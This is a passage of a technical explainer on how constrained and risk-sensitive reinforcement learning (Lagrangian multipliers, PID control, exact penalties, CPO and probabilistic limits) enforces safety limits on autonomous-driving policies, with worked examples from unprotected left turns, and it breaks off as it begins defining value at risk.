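# Constrained and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning for safety limits in autonomous driving

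## How a driving policy learns, and what a safety limit is

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a sequence of decisions using a numerical score of their consequences. In autonomous driving, the program learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what the vehicle observes to an action, such as braking, or to a planned trajectory. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average score. A crash that happens once in many thousand drives barely changes that average, so a policy can score well and still crash unacceptably often. Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on a separate measure of safety, while risk-sensitive reinforcement learning gives bad outcomes more weight in the score. Other methods train a second estimator for risk alone, or check each action before the vehicle executes it. These methods differ in how close they come to guaranteeing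 that the policy stays within a limit, partly because they define "limit" differently.

The unprotected left turn, in which a car crosses oncoming traffic at an intersection without a green arrow, is enough to introduce the concepts. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a taxonomy of 21 driving behaviours, ranks this turn as having the heaviest safety load. The car has to track the signal phase, pedestrians in the near and far crosswalks, drivers opposite who want to turn left themselves, and the time to collision with oncoming vehicles. Caution alone is not enough to complete the turn. In the simulated left turns of *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), oncoming cars either kept their speed or yielded. The weaker planners did not crash, but one ended in deadlock and another waited for cars that would have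 let it through.

### From reward to policy

At each time step $t$, the policy receives a state $s_t$, which describes the situation, and selects an action $a_t$. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the state consists of the car's own speed and heading, plus the relative distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles, and the action is a single acceleration between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s². This state doesn't include whether an oncoming driver intends to yield, so the same acceleration from the same state can lead to a clear path on one occasion and a closing gap on another. The transition probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ describes how likely each possible next state is. States, actions, transitions and rewards together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens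 next, which is only approximately true when other drivers' intentions are hidden.

After each action the policy receives a reward $r_t$, a number for progress and comfort. The quantity to maximize is the return, the discounted sum of future rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten decisions per second, a reward ten seconds ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) stresses that the action with the higher immediate reward can have the lower return. For example, pulling into the intersection brings immediate progress but may leave the car stuck in front of a truck two seconds later.

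No one can read the return off a single moment, so most of the methods here train an estimator of it, called a critic. The task critic $Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)$ estimates the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$, if the policy takes over from there. It learns by bootstrapping, which means that a later estimate corrects an earlier one. Suppose the car waits at the yield line and the critic puts the value of creeping forward at 5. The car creeps forward, collects a reward of 0.1 and arrives in a state where the critic's value for the policy's next action is 6. The training target is then

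$$y = r_t + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) = 0.1 + 0.99 \times 6 = 6.04,$$

and the update moves the old estimate some way from 5 towards 6.04. Over many drives, news of a completed turn travels backwards in this manner to the decisions that made it possible. Errors travel the same way. A critic that has seen few collisions has little to pass back about them.

The algorithm uses the critic to train the policy, which is called the actor. For each state in a batch of training data, it computes which small change of action would raise $Q_{\text{task}}$ and adjusts the actor's parameters to move the action in that direction. Critic and actor updates alternate.

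An on-policy method learns only from drives made by the current policy. In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set out to replace on-policy code bases that needed tens of millions of interactions. An off-policy method stores and reuses every transition, so it can also learn from old logs and human demonstrations.

### Cost as a separate signal

The simplest way to discourage crashes is to subtract a penalty from the reward. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) does this for its ordinary reinforcement learning baselines in MetaDrive, a widely used driving simulator. The car receives +10 for reaching the destination, −5 for driving off the road, and −1 for a crash. If the drive continues after the impact, a car that crashes once and still arrives collects 9 from these terms, while a car that waits at a yield line forever collects 0. An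 algorithm that maximizes return would therefore favor crashing and arriving over never moving.

If the penalty is too high, the car may not move at all. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) tested several values. A collision penalty of −1.5 gave the safest policy that was still acceptably fast, and at −5 the car stayed where it started. There may be a weight that prevents reckless driving and still lets the car move, but it depends on the rest of the reward, and a designer has to find it by trial. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that a weighted sum of reward and penalty does not guarantee that the policy respects any particular limit.

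Constrained methods therefore keep two signals. The reward $r_t$ stays reserved for progress and comfort, and a cost $c_t$ records safety violations. Zhang and colleagues use the usual driving version:

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the car collides or leaves the road} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The cost return is the discounted sum of costs. A second critic, the risk critic $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$, can estimate it by the same bootstrapping, with $c_t$ in place of $r_t$. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the goal is to maximize expected return while keeping the expected cost return at or below a budget $d$. The most common way to solve a CMDP is Lagrangian training, which adjusts the weight on cost automatically during learning.

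The separation also makes results easier to interpret. In *SafeDreamer* (2023), which uses the same binary cost, the trained policy reached its destination on every MetaDrive test drive but averaged a cost of 2.2 per drive, which the arrival rate alone would not have shown.

A binary cost is crude, though, because it gives a brush with the kerb the same value as a head-on collision. A near miss has a cost of zero, even if the car clears an oncoming bumper by only twenty centimetres. Papers that report a "cost" in MetaDrive also don't all count the same events. The original *MetaDrive* (2021) paper adds 1 at each time step in which the car is in collision with a vehicle, obstacle, sidewalk or building, so one long scrape can outweigh several short impacts. The offline tasks in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) count speeding as well.

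Sparse cost signals are another difficulty. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* that CMDP methods often fail to reach zero violations because the cost signal becomes sparser as the policy improves. If a policy crashes in one left turn out of ten thousand, the risk critic has only one crash to learn from in all those turns.

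### Four meanings of a safety limit

In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) found the term "safe reinforcement learning" used for consistent performance, respecting constraints, having the right objective and accepting human intervention. Respecting constraints is the relevant sense here, and it can mean at least four different things. The cost return of one drive, $C=\sum_t \gamma^t c_t$, varies from drive to drive because traffic varies.

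| Limit | Condition on the policy π | A record that still meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Low expected cost | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d$ | With $d=0.1$: ten unsafe steps in one drive out of 100 |
| Low tail cost | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ | With $\alpha=0.05$, $d=0.1$: one unsafe step in one drive out of 200 |
| Low probability of any violation | $\Pr_\pi(c_t=1 \text{ for some } t) \le \delta$ | With $\delta=0.001$: one crash in 1,000 drives |
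| No violation at any step | $\Pr_\pi(c_t=0 \text{ for every } t) = 1$ | Only drives without an unsafe step |

CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst fraction α of drives.

Which of two policies counts as safer can depend on the condition used. Suppose policy A touches the kerb for a single time step in one drive out of ten, and policy B leaves the road for ten time steps in one drive out of a hundred. Without discounting, both have an expected cost of 0.1, so they either both meet a limit on expected cost or both exceed it. B has the lower probability of a violation (1%, compared with 10% for A), but A has the lower average cost over its worst 1% of drives (1, compared with 10 for B).

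### Which limit implies which

A policy with no violation at any step has zero cost on every drive, so it meets every other limit in the table. The remaining implications hold only under certain conditions.

A limit on tail cost implies the same limit on expected cost, because the worst drives cannot average less than all drives together. Since cost is never negative, limiting expected cost to $\alpha d$ is also enough to keep the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of drives at or below $d$. For the worst 5% of drives, this limit on expected cost is one-twentieth of the tail limit.

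The step from expected cost to the probability of a violation appears in Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The chance that at least one step is unsafe cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual steps (Boole's inequality), and that sum is the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$\Pr_\pi(c_t=1 \text{ for some } t) \;\le\; \sum_t \Pr_\pi(c_t=1) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

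Keeping the expected count at or below δ therefore keeps the probability of any violation at or below δ. This result requires an undiscounted count and is informative only when δ is below 1. The MetaDrive paper trains its constrained baselines with a cost limit of 1, which a policy could satisfy with one unsafe step in every drive. Discounting also weakens the bound. At $\gamma=0.99$ and ten steps per second, a crash ten seconds into the drive adds only 0.37 to the cost return, so a discounted limit of 0.01 allows a 2.7% chance of that crash. Kushwaha and colleagues are right to include the qualifier when they call a discounted binary cost "essentially" the probability of failure.

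A low probability of violation does not ensure a low expected cost if a bad drive can accumulate many unsafe steps. The two are equal when the drive ends at its first violation and costs are not discounted, because each drive then has either 0 or 1 unsafe steps. Zhang and colleagues tried ending drives at the first cost signal but stopped because the policies failed to learn useful driving skills.

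With an undiscounted binary cost and one common threshold δ below 1, the order from strongest to weakest is thus

$$\text{no violation} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le\delta \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le\delta \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr_\pi(\text{any violation})\le\delta.$$

How strict a limit is depends as much on its numerical value as on its form. The probability limit comes last, but in practice a designer would set it far lower than a typical cost budget, and a probability limit of one in a million is much stricter than an expected cost of 0.1.

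When the threshold $d$ is zero, the four conditions are equivalent, because a non-negative cost that averages zero must be zero on essentially every drive. Setting $d=0$ does not guarantee this in practice, because a learning algorithm can only estimate $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]$ from finite data and an imperfect critic, and these estimates are least informative when violations are rare. Zhang and colleagues aim for zero cost at every time step but still give their Lagrangian method a limit of 0.1.

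Wachi and colleagues describe seven formulations, which fall into two families. The first limits the expected total cost, the expected number of visits to unsafe states, the expected cost at each step, or the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The second requires a condition on the total cost of each drive, or on the cost of each step, to hold with probability one. CVaR is not among the seven.

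A per-step limit isn't necessarily a hard constraint, which must hold at every step of every drive. The requirement $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t]\le 0.001$ applies at every step but only limits the average over drives, so it allows up to a 10% chance of a violation across a left turn of 100 steps. A limit that holds with probability one can also allow violations. For example, a policy can satisfy $C\le 2$ on every drive and still hit something twice each time.

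The survey also shows how to turn such a per-drive budget into a rule for each step. The car carries its remaining budget along as part of the state, starting from $\eta_0=d$ and updating

$$\eta_{t+1} = (\eta_t - c_t)/\gamma.$$

The total stays within $d$ exactly when $c_t\le\eta_t$ at every step. With $d=0$, this is the hard constraint again. It is harder to determine from which states any policy can meet the limit. A car already halfway across the lane with a truck one second away may have no safe action left. The states where a safe action still exists form the feasible set, which has its own theory.

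Wachi and colleagues note that requiring a safety limit to hold with probability one usually gives higher safety and lower reward. For the left turn, that means longer waits at the yield line. Wachi and colleagues also distinguish algorithms that are safe only after training has converged from those that are also safe during training. A policy that learns on a public road has to be safe from its first turn, whereas violating the limit in a simulator wastes only computing time.

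### Theorems, simulations and road tests

The evidence for these methods comes from theorems, simulator experiments, tests in recorded traffic, and tests on vehicles. Each kind supports different claims, and the following sections cover them in that order.

A theorem covers every drive that meets its assumptions, including drives nobody has run, but those assumptions may not hold on real roads. A simulator experiment shows only what happened in simulated traffic. The 2019 work on probabilistic guarantees includes both. Its theory gives a 0.9999 probability of safety under its model of traffic, and its policies had no collisions in 10,000 simulations. If those simulations were independent, they rule out a collision rate above about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. They are therefore consistent with the theorem but too few to confirm its figure, and neither result excludes a crash. Smaller experiments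 rule out much less. The best planner in the 2026 left-turn study had no collisions in 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 14% at the same confidence level.

Tests in recorded traffic start from scenes that real drivers produced, so the situations are more likely to be realistic, but the other road users may only replay their logged paths. A replayed oncoming car will not brake for a policy that turns in front of it, so a collision may result as much from the replay as from the policy. Vehicle tests use real sensors, brakes and delays, but they are slow and expensive and therefore cover few drives. If a policy crashes once in a million turns, a crash would probably not appear in a test of a few hundred.

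## What a limit on expected cost guarantees

A crash that is too rare to appear in a test is also hard to train against. One remedy is to penalize crashes so heavily that even rare ones noticeably lower the average score. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) analyzes how such a penalty affects learning.

### The trouble with a large crash penalty

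Their argument concerns the return $R$ of a whole drive. Without an accident, $R$ lies between −1 and 1, depending on how well the drive went. With an accident, $R=-r$. If accidents have probability $p$, they change the expected return by $-pr$. Now suppose that a reckless policy earns $b$ more than a cautious one on accident-free drives, because it completes more left turns. The penalty outweighs this benefit only if $pr > b$, or

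$$r > \frac{b}{p}.$$

Unless $b$ is tiny, the penalty has to be of order $1/p$, which is about a billion for the paper's example of one accident in a billion drives.

The variance of the return is $\mathbb{E}[R^2]-(\mathbb{E}[R])^2$. Drives with an accident contribute $pr^2$ to the first term, and the mean cannot be further from zero than $pr+(1-p)$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)\;\ge\; pr^2-(pr+1-p)^2 .$$

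With $r=1/p$, the right-hand side is $1/p-(2-p)^2$, which is close to $1/p$ when $p$ is small. At one accident in a billion drives, the standard deviation of the return is about 31,600, while the returns of two accident-free drives differ by at most 2. A policy-gradient algorithm, which makes the actions of high-return drives more likely, has to detect this small difference despite the much larger variation. Estimating the mean return with a standard error of 0.1 would take about $10^{11}$ drives.

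The usual way to reduce this noise is to subtract a baseline, such as a typical return, from each drive's return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the algorithm then has the same problem estimating the baseline, because it has to use equally noisy data. They also note that it takes $1/p$ drives on average to see one accident.

The second difficulty is harder to avoid than the first. A separate binary cost has a variance of only about $p$, so splitting cost from reward removes the enormous numbers, but estimating $p$ to within 10% still takes about $100/p$ drives. A simulator can reduce that number by staging dangerous scenes more often than they occur in traffic, as long as the algorithm corrects for the altered frequencies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that the hard constraints belong in a trajectory planner outside the learned policy.

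### Letting the algorithm set the penalty

A constrained Markov decision process starts from a budget instead of a penalty. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected cost return. The problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d .$$

Lagrangian training replaces the constraint with a weight $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, and works with the function

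$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

For a fixed λ, maximizing this function is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r_t-\lambda c_t$. The multiplier is therefore also a crash penalty, but one that the algorithm adjusts. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the price of violating the constraint.

The off-policy version that Zhang and colleagues use for driving trains an actor, two critics and λ together. Take a car at the yield line, with λ = 2 and a budget of 0.1. For entering the gap, the task critic's value is 6 and the risk critic's is 0.3. For waiting, the values are 5 and 0.05. One update has three parts:

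1. Each critic moves towards its bootstrapped target.
2. The actor moves towards actions with a higher $Q_{\text{task}}-\lambda Q_{\text{risk}}$. Entering scores 6 − 0.6 = 5.4 and waiting scores 5 − 0.1 = 4.9, so the update favors entering.
3. The multiplier moves by its learning rate $\eta_\lambda$ times the excess cost, and never below zero: $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda(\overline{Q}_{\text{risk}}-d)\big)$, where $\overline{Q}_{\text{risk}}$ is the average over the batch. If that average is 0.3, λ rises.

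At λ = 4, entering and waiting both score 4.8. Above 4, waiting wins.

The multiplier λ can take a long time to reach the value needed to enforce the limit. Zhang and colleagues set the actor's learning rate to 0.0003 and the multiplier's to 0.00001. With plain gradient steps, exceeding the cost limit by 0.2 adds only 0.000002 to λ per update, so going from 2 to 4 would take a million updates. The multiplier's rate is deliberately low because the known convergence proofs assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) conclude that training may therefore pass through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

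Stooke and colleagues also explain that return and cost have separate critics because a single critic trained on $r_t-\lambda c_t$ would become outdated whenever λ changed.

In the formula, the budget applies to the expected cost from the start of a drive, but the update in step 3 of the code averages the risk critic over whatever states are in the batch. If most stored states come from quiet stretches of road, that average can be below 0.1 even when the expected cost of a complete drive is above 0.1.

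Lagrangian training also has the $1/p$ problem. If the budget allows only crashes of probability $p$, λ has to settle at a value of order $1/p$ to outweigh the benefit of reckless driving. The actor's objective then multiplies every error of the risk critic by that value. With λ at one million, an error of one in a million in $Q_{\text{risk}}$ changes the objective as much as one unit of return. Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by $1+\lambda$, which keeps the size of the policy updates stable but leaves the ratio of cost noise to reward unchanged.

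### What strong duality requires

Adjusting λ alone can solve the constrained problem only if strong duality holds. For each $\lambda\ge 0$, let $D(\lambda)=\max_\pi\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$. A policy within the budget has $J_C(\pi)-d\le 0$, so its Lagrangian value is at least its return, and $D(\lambda)$ is at least the best return achievable within the budget. Lagrangian training searches for the λ that minimizes $D(\lambda)$. Under strong duality, the minimum equals that best return.

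Strong duality holds even though the problem isn't convex in the policy, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses. The proof for finite problems describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Expected return and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies, and so are the conditions that determine which frequencies are possible. The constrained problem therefore becomes a linear program, for which strong duality is a standard result.

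The argument needs fixed transition probabilities and the freedom to choose any policy, including randomized ones. With continuous states, the usual proof also needs at least one policy with an expected cost strictly below the budget. No such policy exists when $d=0$, because costs are never negative. A neural network can represent only some policies, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) shows that strong duality still holds approximately if the network is flexible enough. The same paper notes that the theorem does not make the problem solvable in every case. The algorithm must still find the best policy for each λ, and gradient steps on a neural network may fail to find it.

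The lowest $D(\lambda)$ may not equal the best achievable return when traffic probabilities, such as the chance that an oncoming driver yields, are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example where a transition probability is known only to lie within a range and the policy has to perform well for the worst value. In this example, the lowest $D(\lambda)$ is strictly above the best achievable return unless the range shrinks to a single value.

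Even with strong duality, the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at the best λ may break the limit. Suppose the car can follow one of two policies on a drive. Turning assertively has a return of 10 and an expected cost of 0.3, and waiting has a return of 2 and no cost. With a budget of 0.1, the best solution is to turn assertively on a third of drives, for an average return of about 4.7. The corresponding multiplier is

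$$\lambda^*=\frac{10-2}{0.3}\approx 26.7 .$$

At this λ, the assertive policy scores 10 − 8 = 2, the same as waiting. An actor that maximizes the Lagrangian could therefore converge to always turning, which uses three times the budget, or to never turning. Kushwaha and colleagues mention randomized optimal policies for problems with several constraints, but here the optimal policy must be randomized even with a single constraint.

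### Why the multiplier oscillates

In the example, a slightly lower λ makes the assertive policy best and a slightly higher one makes waiting best. An algorithm that keeps correcting λ can easily alternate between the two policies.

The update rule makes these swings worse because λ accumulates past excess cost. λ keeps growing as long as the cost is above the budget, even if the cost is already falling fast. When the cost reaches the budget, λ is at its peak and continues to push the policy towards caution. It comes down only after the cost has been below the budget for a while, and by then the policy may have become too risky again. In control engineering, a correction proportional to accumulated error is called integral control. Stooke and colleagues recognized its characteristic lag in their training curves, where λ trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

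The equations of motion show where damping comes from. Let $x$ be the policy parameters, $f(x)$ the negative of the return and $g(x)=J_C-d$ the excess cost. When the updates are very small and the constraint is an equality, training follows

$$\ddot{x}+A\dot{x}+\eta_\lambda\, g(x)\nabla g(x)=0,\qquad A=\nabla^2 f+\lambda\nabla^2 g .$$

This is the equation of a spring with friction. The last term pulls the parameters back toward the budget, and the matrix $A$ supplies the friction. If $A$ is positive definite, the parameters settle at a point that satisfies the constraint, but they may overshoot the budget many times first. For a neural network, $A$ is not guaranteed to be positive definite.

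The remedy in Stooke and colleagues is PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta=J_C-d$ is the current excess, $I$ is the accumulated excess, and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term adds $K_P\nabla g\nabla g^{\top}$ to $A$. The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can only add friction.

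Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the cost falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three iterations. With integral control alone and $K_I=1$, λ rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and stays there. Adding a proportional term with $K_P=1$ makes λ 0.4, 0.4 and then 0.3, so it falls as the cost reaches the budget. A derivative term can raise λ before the cost exceeds the budget. If the cost jumps from 0.02 to 0.08 with no accumulated excess, also setting $K_D=1$ brings λ to 0.04.

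Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards on the floor. With a four-legged robot and cost limits from 50 to 200 per 1,000-step episode, the integral rule produced large oscillations, which a proportional term damped. Raising $K_I$ alone also stopped the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot collected less reward. The derivative term prevented the initial overshoot.

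These limits are far looser than any that would be acceptable on a road, and costs occurred often enough to measure at every iteration. If one drive in ten thousand ended in a crash, most batches would contain no cost, and the proportional and derivative terms would have nothing to respond to. PID control reduces violations during training, but it doesn't change the limit, which the finished policy still only has to meet on average.

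### When a fixed penalty is enough

Zhang and colleagues avoid the oscillation by not adjusting the weight at all. Their method relies on the exact penalty theorem, which concerns the objective

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)-\kappa\,\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

According to the theorem, this problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if κ is at least the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. Unlike an ordinary crash penalty, the penalty here applies only to cost above the budget.

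In the example with two policies, let $q$ be the fraction of drives on which the car turns assertively. An ordinary penalty gives the score $2+8q-0.3\kappa q$. At κ = 25 the score rises with $q$, so the car always turns assertively, and at κ = 30 it falls with $q$, so the car never does. No fixed κ makes $q = 1/3$ the unique optimum under this penalty. The exact penalty with κ = 30 makes it the unique optimum, because the score rises until the budget is used up and then falls. At κ = $\lambda^*$, however, every $q$ from one third to one has the same score, and all of these policies except $q = 1/3$ exceed the budget. The theorem is therefore safest read as requiring κ to be strictly larger than $\lambda^*$.

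*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar jump with ordinary penalties. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost when it left a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. In the 2019 driving experiments, a collision penalty of −5 similarly kept the car at its starting point.

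However, nobody knows $\lambda^*$ in advance. It grows with the scale of the reward, and for rare crashes it is of order $1/p$. Zhang and colleagues used κ = 5, found that the cost might not fall if κ was too small, and recommended searching values above 5. Their algorithm also applies the $\max$ to the risk critic's value in each state of the batch instead of to the overall average. This is stricter than a single budget and closer to the methods that give every state its own multiplier.

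### How far one update can overshoot

Lagrangian training and exact penalties are meant to produce a final policy that meets the budget. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training near the budget as well. CPO predicts the cost of a new policy before adopting it and limits how much each update can change the policy.

The prediction uses the cost advantage $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$, which is how much more future cost action $a$ brings in state $s$ than the policy's average action there. For a current policy $\pi_k$ and a new policy $\pi'$, the exact difference in expected cost is

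$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi_k)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi',\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big].$$

The average is over the states that the new policy will visit, which are unknown because the car has never driven with that policy. CPO instead uses the states from the old policy's drives and requires the predicted cost to stay within $d$.

The error of this substitution depends on how much the two policies differ. Let $\varepsilon_C$ be the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state, and let $D_{TV}$ be the total variation distance, which is half the summed difference between the two policies' action probabilities. Achiam and colleagues prove that the error is at most

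$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k}\big[D_{TV}(s)\big].$$

CPO controls a related measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and keeps its average over states at or below a step size $\delta_{KL}$. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the divergence. The average distance is then at most $\sqrt{\delta_{KL}/2}$, and inserting this into the error gives the worst case:

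$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta_{KL}}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta_{KL}=0.01$ and $\varepsilon_C=1$, the second term, which is the permitted excess over the limit, is about 1,400. If the cost at each step lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)=100$. The permitted excess is therefore 14 times the largest possible total, so the theorem provides no protection for these values. Reducing the excess to 0.1 with the same $\varepsilon_C$ would require a step size $\delta_{KL}$ of about $5\times10^{-11}$, which is 200 million times smaller.

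Average divergence is also a poor measure of how much the policy changes in rare scenes. If a particular kind of left turn makes up 0.1% of the states, the divergence there can be as high as 10 while the average stays at 0.01. One permitted update could therefore completely change the policy in those turns.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO, has a bound with the same factor $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$. According to the paper, both bounds omit the error from estimating advantages and costs from a limited number of drives.

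In practice, CPO exceeds the limit by much less than its bound allows. It kept the cost close to the limit in all of the simulated robot tasks in the 2017 paper, while a Lagrangian baseline often overshot or overcorrected. This is partly because the algorithm has safeguards that are not in the theorem. It rechecks each proposed update against the sampled data and shortens it if necessary, and when no permitted update meets the limit, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. Most of the experiments also used a stricter cost, which included the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state. CPO still came close to the limit without this stricter cost. But the robots could easily reach an unsafe state, so the algorithm had plenty of violations to learn from.

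### What the average leaves out

A policy that meets the budget exactly can still be predictably dangerous. Suppose one drive in ten includes a left turn across dense traffic, and the policy crashes on every such turn but never anywhere else. If each crash costs 1 and discounting is negligible, the expected cost is 0.1, so the policy is feasible under a budget of 0.1.

Training can push the policy towards such a result. A single multiplier applies the same penalty to a crash in every scene, so the remaining violations will tend to occur where avoiding them loses the most reward. If forcing a left turn through dense traffic earns more reward than a long wait, even with an impact, the optimal policy will concentrate its allowed violations there.

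The expected cost also depends on the mix of scenes. If the same car moves to a route where half the drives include the dense turn, its expected cost rises from 0.1 to 0.5 without any change to the policy.

One response is to set several limits. Achiam and colleagues define a CMDP with any number of cost functions, each with its own limit, so a designer could count crashes in dense left turns separately and limit them to an expected 0.001 per drive. As these turns occur in a tenth of drives, the policy could crash in at most 1% of them. This works for dangers that the designer has listed in advance, but a category's average can still hide a high crash rate in a hazardous combination within it, such as a dense turn in low sun.

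### From expected cost to a probability limit

A better approach is to choose a cost and a budget that together limit the probability of any violation, which requires a small enough budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for drives of fixed length, including when costs are discounted.

Let $U_t$ be 1 if the state at step $t$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, for steps 0 to $T$, and let δ be the tolerated probability of a violation. The cost at each step is

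$$c_t=U_t-\frac{\delta}{T+1},$$

and the budget is zero. A safe step thus earns a small credit and an unsafe step costs almost 1. Without discounting, the credits over a full drive add up to δ, so meeting the budget means that the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. By the union bound, which is Boole's inequality from the previous section, the probability of at least one unsafe step is then at most δ too.

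With discounting, the bound needs a correction. Every step has $\gamma^t\ge\gamma^T$, so dividing the discounted count by $\gamma^T$ makes it at least as large as the plain count. This gives

$$\Pr(\text{any violation})\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}U_t\Big]\;\le\;\gamma^{-T}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^tU_t\Big]\;\le\;\delta\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{(T+1)(1-\gamma)\gamma^{T}} .$$

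The fraction on the right equals 1 when there is no discounting, but it grows quickly with the length of the drive. At ten steps per second and $\gamma=0.99$:

| Length of drive | Factor on δ | Guaranteed limit for δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.7 | 0.17% |
| 30 seconds | 6.4 | 0.64% |
| 60 seconds | 69 | 6.9% |
| 100 seconds | 2,300 | none (the bound exceeds 100%) |

A designer can restore the original limit by dividing the credit per step by this factor, but this makes the constraint much stricter. The correction is modest for a single left turn, but for a drive of 1,000 steps, the maximum in Zhang and colleagues' MetaDrive experiments, the designer would have to divide the credit by 2,300.

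This construction addresses the problem in the dense left turn example. With δ = 0.001, a policy that crashes in one drive out of ten far exceeds the limit. A policy could still crash every time it meets a scene that occurs in one drive out of 2,000, but δ now limits how common such scenes can be.

The guarantee applies only if training achieves an expected count of δ or less. The risk critic's error therefore has to be small compared with δ, and the cost has to include every kind of violation that matters. The traffic must also match the distribution over which the expectation is taken.

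Mestres and colleagues propose a training method for enforcing this limit. Each update chooses the parameter change closest to the reward gradient among those that meet a condition on the estimated cost. They prove that, with high probability, the violation during training stays below the bias of the estimates plus a term that shrinks as more drives are sampled. If each drive's cost estimate lies between −1 and 1, the permitted sampling error is 0.001 and the permitted chance of failure is 1% per update, the first of two conditions in their theorem requires about 12 million drives for every update. The number required by the second condition grows with the number of policy parameters. The chance of failure also adds up over updates.

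The experiments by Mestres and colleagues, on a humanoid robot and a small drone, did not meet these conditions. Directly limiting the probability of violation tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was too sparse, so they trained with a smoothed version of the cost above that also rewards distance from the unsafe region. The resulting policies broke the limits less often than policies trained without a constraint. In a squatting task, they were also safer than a Lagrangian baseline with similar performance, but an ordinary penalty did about as well once its weight was well chosen. Mestres and colleagues report that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, and they have no tight bound on the bias of their estimates.

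A developer can check the finished policy without relying on the critic. By the same calculation that bounded the collision rate in the 2019 simulations, confirming δ = 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent drives without a violation. Confirming the one-in-a-billion target of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues takes three billion. The developer must start the count again after any further training of the policy.

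## Why a risk-sensitive objective is not a hard limit

An expected-cost budget can allow a policy that crashes on every dense left turn. Risk-sensitive methods focus on the worst drives instead, usually through conditional value at risk (CVaR). Maximizing the CVaR of the return makes a policy more cautious but does not limit its crash rate. Constraining the CVaR of the cost does, but for rare crashes this is equivalent to a smaller expected-cost budget.

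### Value at risk and CVaR

Let $F^{-1}(u)$ be the cost that a fraction $u$ of drives does not exceed. Then

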